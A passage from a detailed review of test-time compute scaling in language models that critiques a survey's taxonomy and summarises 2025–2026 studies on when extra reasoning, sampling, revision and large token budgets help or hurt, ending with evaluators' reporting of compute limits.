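| Search | Beam search, lookahead search | Tree search | None | None |
| Verification | Verifier | Self-evaluation | None | None |
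| Aggregation | Best-of-*N*, plain or weighted; combining step scores | None | None | None |
| Where | Mathematics | Games, open-ended tasks | Mathematics, code, science | Mathematics, science |
| How well | Pass@1, comparison at equal computation | Success rate, scores from a judge model | Pass@1, vote among 64, contest ratings, win rate | Pass@1, Control, Scaling |

The table's entry for Snell and colleagues breaks their study into useful parts but leaves some out. It lists no tuning, although they fine-tuned one model to revise answers and another to score steps, and no stimulation, although revision was half of the study. The survey's text gives their beam search as an example of hybrid scaling, but the table classifies the work as parallel and sequential.

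Tree of Thoughts is easiest to follow in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Yao and colleagues treated each of the three operations as a "thought." GPT-4 first proposed several operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rated three times whether each resulting set of numbers could make 24, answering "sure," "maybe" or "impossible." Using breadth-first search, the program kept the best five sets, asked for further operations on each, and repeated the process until one number remained. For crosswords they used depth-first search, which follows the most promising path and backs up when the model judges that the path can't succeed.

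On 100 of the harder games, GPT-4 solved 4% with ordinary chain of thought and 9% with a vote among 100 chains. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five. Chain of thought reached only 49% even when any correct answer among 100 independent chains counted. About 60% of those chains had already failed after the first operation, which explains why checking partial solutions helped so much. The game suits this approach unusually well because it has only three steps and a model can often rule out a partial solution immediately when the remaining numbers are too small or too large.

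GPT-4 produced the ratings through prompting, with no extra training. The survey's main table correctly lists this as self-evaluation, but its table of verification techniques lists it as fine-tuning a model to be a verifier.

R1's row has a different problem. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues divide reinforcement learning into methods with a reward model and methods without one. They put GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, in the first group and R1's rule-based training in the second. This confuses the reward model with the value network. GRPO removes PPO's value network, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, but the usual version can still use either a reward model or a reward that a program can verify, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The algorithm and the source of the reward should be separate entries.

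The row also lists the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers as a metric but shows no aggregation. The vote was an optional addition to R1, and a single row cannot separate a model from the different procedures people run on it.

### The survey's advice and its history of the field

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues write that "almost any task" can benefit from test-time scaling. They cite strong results in mathematics, code and games. For open-ended work, they cite "community observations" and admit that results are hard to measure. Their section on agents includes a counterexample, a study in which additional calls to a model helped with easy queries but could hurt on hard ones.

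The survey recommends no single best method ("No free lunch") because the best use of computation depends on how hard and how open-ended the question is. This fits what Snell and colleagues found about difficulty.

*What, How, Where, and How Well?* recommends that beginners try a model already trained by reinforcement learning to see how much test-time scaling could add. For building a cheap system, it suggests starting with techniques that need no training and fine-tuning only if those work. It also suggests stopping early once several answers agree or a verifier is confident. These are sensible starting points, though the survey gives no costs or thresholds. The project page invites readers to contribute their own practical guidelines.

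The survey describes internal scaling as more efficient because it calls the model only once. But R1 can generate thousands of tokens in a single call, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the compute used.

"What, How, Where, and How Well?" describes the field's development in three stages. In 2022 and 2023, researchers used prompts and structured procedures to draw out better reasoning. In 2024, process reward models and tree search produced large amounts of scored reasoning, which became training data. Then o1 and R1 showed that "pure RL" could produce long reasoning too. That description fits R1-Zero better than R1, which also learned from examples, as the survey notes in its next paragraph. The survey also notes that the line between tuning and inference-time methods was blurring, since models were learning to do in one pass what had once required an external search.

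### Where the categories overlap

The labels "parallel", "sequential" and "hybrid" describe the shape of a computation, while "internal" describes what controls it, so a method can be both internal and sequential. In the main table, eight of the 12 methods labelled internal also have a label for shape. R1 and s1 are among the four that don't, although each writes one long chain in which every token builds on those before it.

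The survey's classification of s1 as internal is especially awkward because Muennighoff and colleagues classified their method as sequential, and Niklas Muennighoff also co-authored the survey. In internal scaling, the model decides when to stop, but s1's budget forcing overrides that decision. The trained model fits the definition only when it runs without budget forcing. The label has nevertheless spread to *Visual Document Understanding and Reasoning* (2025), which gives budget forcing as an example of a model allocating its tokens "autonomously."

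Wu avoids the problem by classifying control separately from whether the computation is sequential or parallel. Scaling is "manual" if a person or program sets the amount of computation and "natural" if the model does. R1 is then natural and sequential, a forced "Wait" is manual and sequential, and majority voting is manual and parallel.

Other papers have used all or part of the scheme. *VerilogMonkey* (2025), a study of generating code for hardware design, adopts all four classes. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers only models with fixed parameters, so it omits the internal class. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) keeps the internal class but omits the hybrid one.

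The main table also lists the metrics each study used but not the results, so readers cannot use it to rank the methods. Adding the results wouldn't solve this, because the studies used different models, problems and budgets.

The scheme is still useful as a description. It allows combined labels, which 12 of the 29 methods have, and it separates components that papers usually present as a package. For example, Tree of Thoughts and the beam search of Snell and colleagues both extend and prune partial solutions, but the first prompts a general model as its verifier and the second trains a special one. A researcher can therefore change the verifier without changing the search. Researchers can also use empty cells to find new experiments. The s1 row is empty under search, verification and aggregation, and Muennighoff and colleagues added all three in a further test.

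### Two classifications from 2026

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri and colleagues begin with the tree of every reply a model could write to a prompt. Each branching point is an unfinished reply, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a complete reply. They then ask where in this tree a method uses its computation.

Single-trajectory methods extend or revise one text, as s1 does. Leaf-level methods complete several answers before comparing them, as in voting and best-of-*N*. Prefix-level methods compare unfinished texts and decide which to continue, as in Tree of Thoughts. These categories resemble the survey's sequential, parallel and hybrid forms, but they use a more exact test, which is whether the score of one unfinished answer affects the computation that another receives. This scheme treats training separately, so it needs no internal class.

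A single trajectory that starts with a misconception can recover only by correcting itself. Leaf-level methods keep every candidate, but with more candidates a flawed scorer has more chances to select a wrong one. Prefix-level search can save computation by dropping weak candidates early, but if it drops every beginning that leads to a right answer, no later step can reach one. Prefix-level search also returns answers that depend on one another, so the pass@k estimator loses its usual meaning. Hariri and colleagues accept that many systems combine these approaches. For example, the beam search of Snell and colleagues prunes unfinished solutions and then chooses among the completed ones.

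Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, instead classify methods by whether new information reaches the model. They call both long reasoning and repeated sampling "internal" because every token comes from the same parameters and prompt, whereas repeated sampling is usually external under the survey's definition. Their alternative is interaction, in which the model produces something, an outside instrument tests or measures it, and the model uses the result to revise its output.

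They add that feedback helps only with faults the instrument can detect. A program that checks the form of code can miss an error that appears when the code runs. A screenshot can crop out text that overflows a slide. A vision model judging screenshots of 15 figures rated 14 as perfect, but direct measurement of the layout found only three without defects.

Li and Shi tested the idea with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. Best-of-*N* levelled off at 86.7%, or 13 of the 15 tasks, even though it used the tests themselves to pick the best program. With the same token budget, a loop that showed the model its failed tests and let it revise its program reached 100% in all three runs.

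The comparison supports feeding test results back to the model, but it is weaker evidence for a fixed limit on what sampling can achieve. The methods' scores differ by two tasks, and a larger sample could still include a program that the model rarely writes. The loop also received details from the tests that later graded it, including the expected outputs, while best-of-*N* used those tests only to choose among finished programs. A programmer whose tests cover only part of the required behaviour might see a smaller gain.

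The survey by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues places outside information under more than one axis. Tools and unit tests appear under verification, alongside models that judge their own work, and feedback from an environment appears under agentic tasks. A reader could therefore give the same labels to a loop that runs the code and to one that only asks the model whether the code looks right. Li and Shi compared these two kinds of feedback on programs with faulty behaviour, and running the code led to a working program at much lower cost.

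## Where extra computation has helped and failed, June 2025 to December 2026

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues wrote that almost any task can benefit from test-time scaling and that no single method is best everywhere. Later experiments support the claim about methods much better than the claim about tasks.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. In the simplest, the prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange," continues with one to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities, and ends with a question about the number of fruits, which is always 2. In other tasks, the model must ignore distracting Python code, predict grades from data with misleading features, or solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

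Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the counting questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. On questions with five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them.

R1's drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appeared only when Gema and colleagues sorted five answers to the same question by length, as Zeng and colleagues had done. A confused model may write more, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When Gema and colleagues instead asked R1 for more reasoning, the pattern disappeared. Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so its drop, though smaller, is better evidence that extra reasoning can itself do harm.

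The effect also depended on the task. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed the grade predictions. Accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on the standard arithmetic sets MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K, and on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. The study shows that such failures exist but can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

### Questions of fact

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without access to search. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 mini, three models distilled from R1, and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

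For most of the models, more reasoning brought little or no consistent gain. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, even when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. The Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning off. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

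More reasoning changed how often some models answered. The share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, although the prompt told it to answer only when sure. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain why accuracy stayed flat. They argue that further processing by a fixed model cannot add information the model lacks. Nobody can derive a stranger's birthday from general principles, for example. The argument is correct but incomplete, because a model may hold a fact that it fails to retrieve in a quick answer.

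*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it on raised coverage on simple factual questions for all three. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a cleaned version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. More filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens and then made results worse. Real reasoning worked better than filler, mainly because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer.

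*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the same explanation. In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and under 20% of those it had not encoded.

These results are consistent, since Zhao and colleagues also note that some reasoning can be better than none. More reasoning helps at first, then stops helping or lowers performance. *MemoReason* (2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions that require arithmetic or inference, where gpt-oss-20b scored 90.8% at low reasoning effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high.

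### Which method for which model

Agarwal and colleagues studied how the best strategy varies between models, using AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On easy problems, shorter answers were more accurate for all eight models. The models differed on hard problems, where Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer answers and 22% of its shorter ones, while R1 was right in 48% of its longer answers and 61% of its shorter ones.

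They call models like Qwen3-32B "long-horizon" and models like R1 "short-horizon," and they suspect that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm causes the difference. The grouping is loose, because the other two long-horizon models gained only 1 and 5 points from longer answers on hard problems.

The final recommendations depend only on the type of model and the compute budget, whereas Snell and colleagues' recommendations depended on difficulty. With a large budget, every type of model should take a majority vote among many attempts. With a small one, a long-horizon model should answer once, and the others should start several attempts and keep the first to finish. The wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 86.7% by keeping early finishers and 83.3% by majority vote, while Qwen3-32B scored 40% by keeping early finishers and 90% by majority vote.

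The token counts make the early-finish method appear to use less computation than it does. For Qwen3-32B, the study lists an average of 3,500 tokens before the method stops and 3,900 tokens in total. Eight parallel attempts of 3,500 tokens each would generate about 28,000 tokens, so the total seems to leave out the abandoned attempts.

### Charging for every call

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the cost of every call to a model, including calls that only choose between answers. Its benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in competitive programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 jobs in a terminal. The paper compares five low-cost reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once.

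When a method picks one answer from several candidates, its accuracy is a product:

$$P(\text{submits a correct answer})=P(\text{has a correct candidate})\times P(\text{submits it}\mid\text{has one})$$

Accuracy is the product of coverage, the probability of having a correct candidate, and what Yang and colleagues call conversion, the probability of submitting a correct candidate when there is one. With three attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next had a correct candidate for 38 and submitted one for 30, which gives a coverage of 63%, a conversion of 79%, and an accuracy of 50%. It had solved 31 problems with a single answer, so selection errors cancelled the gain from the extra attempts.

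In programming, the selection step decided whether extra attempts helped at all. Each problem came with a few public tests, and the final grade depended on hidden ones. Adding up the five models gives these totals:

| Procedure in programming | Correct out of 500 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 419 | |
| Two answers, chosen by public tests | 450 | +6.2 |
| Three answers, chosen by the same model as judge | 376 | −8.6 |
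| The same three, keeping the first usable answer if the judge fails | 437 | +3.6 |
| The same three, chosen by public tests | 453 | +6.8 |

The judge did so badly largely because it often returned no usable choice, which the original rule counted as a failure. Keeping an existing answer in those cases recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost. Choosing answers by public tests worked better still. It found a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where one existed and cut the cost by 12% to 49%. With this method, choosing from three answers instead of two gained only three submissions. These gains, like those on SWE-bench Lite, depend on having tests to run.

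In mathematics, generating three answers and using a judge to choose among them raised average accuracy by 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). The judge may not have been worth its cost, because a majority vote over the same candidate answers cost 12% to 21% less and was correct 182 times, compared with 186 for the judge with a fallback. The difference in correct answers could be due to chance.

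Workflows are harder to repeat because each action changes the app's state, so the models drafted two or four plans, chose one and carried it out. Average success fell by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. In many of these runs, the model never carried out a plan because it returned no plan or a malformed choice. This happened in as many as 117 of 160 runs for GPT-OSS and 159 of 160 for MiniMax. The averages are therefore weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful. Drafting two plans raised the number of workflows Flash completed from 78 to 82, but it completed only 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

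### When revision pays

Yang and colleagues also give a simple rule for revision. If *p* is the accuracy of the initial answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

Revision raises accuracy only when a model's initial accuracy, *p*, is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and *d* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the threshold is 80%. A model that starts at 60% then gains 5 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise spoiled about 38% of its right answers. At that rate, with 20% of wrong answers still corrected, the threshold would fall to 34%.

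In SELF-POT, revision barely changed average accuracy on the two kinds of task where the rule applies. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points in mathematics and fell by 0.5 points in programming, and only two models were tested.

Repeated revision may not help either. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied three methods that feed earlier answers back to the model. In 53.8% of runs, the method settled within four rounds on a set of similar answers that it rarely left. That is fine if the answers are right, but they estimate that in at least 7.7% of these cases the model was stuck on wrong answers when it could have reached a right one.

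Switching between two different models reduced this early settling by 21.2 points and raised coverage 3.3 points above what the same number of independent attempts achieved. The methods did not use outside feedback, the deciding factor in Li and Shi's coding experiment.

### Replacing a larger model

SELF-POT's prices allow a direct test of whether a cheap model with extra computation can replace an expensive one. In mathematics, Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 of 60 problems at $0.176 per problem, while Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 at $0.103. DeepSeek charges about half as much off-peak, which lowers Flash's cost to $0.088 per problem. At that rate, Flash costs slightly less than Opus per correct answer, about $0.10 against $0.11, but still solves five fewer problems.

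Flash was the better value in programming and needed no extra computation. It solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer to each, at $0.013 per answer. Opus solved 93 at $0.028 per answer, or 99 after the researchers installed a missing software library. On workflows and terminal jobs, none of the extra computation tested in the study brought Flash close to Opus.

This doesn't overturn the result of Snell and colleagues, who compared models using equal numbers of arithmetic operations. API prices also reflect how companies choose to charge. But customers pay those prices, which make the case for using a small model with many attempts much weaker.

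A developer who plans for many attempts from the start can train a different model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for dividing a training budget between a model's size and its data. The new version adds a term for the number of attempts, *k*:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

*L* is a measure of failure, *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The training budget limits 6*ND*, and the budget for answering limits 2*Nk* for each token. A smaller model increases the term in *N* but leaves room for more training data and more attempts. Under the fitted formula, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla recommends.

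The researchers trained such models to check this. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3% with the same budgets. The formulas above give the small model about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts per question, and the larger one about 9 billion tokens and two attempts.

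All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendation for large models is an extrapolation. The scores measure coverage, so they leave out the problem of selecting the right answer.

### One very large budget

OpenAI used a far larger budget on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 it announced a proof that solutions to the three-dimensional equations can break down in finite time, settling one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents worked on it, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

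According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million at that rate, but OpenAI used an internal model whose running cost it has not published.

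The proof is a result at only one compute budget. OpenAI has not reported what the same model achieves with 100 agents or a tenth of the tokens. The model was also new and, according to the company, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so this result can't show how much the budget helped and how much better training did.

### Why a score needs a budget

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured such curves on smaller problems. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. On five of the benchmarks, they measured how much accuracy rose beyond the highest budget in common use:

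| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (terminal jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

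The gains in software are small partly because the usual limits on computation are already high. HealthBench is a clearer exception to "almost any task," since using over 600 times as many tokens produced almost no improvement.

The gains on the other benchmarks are somewhat inflated because models could submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The scores are therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would see. In half of the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

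Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, it also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, a difference large enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about the pace of progress only because they used different token budgets.

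Evaluators need to publish the computation limit and the method used to select answers along with the score, and preferably the whole curve of scores against computation. Transcripts can't replace this information because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model did. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

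A low token limit in a safety test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a risk threshold. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford.
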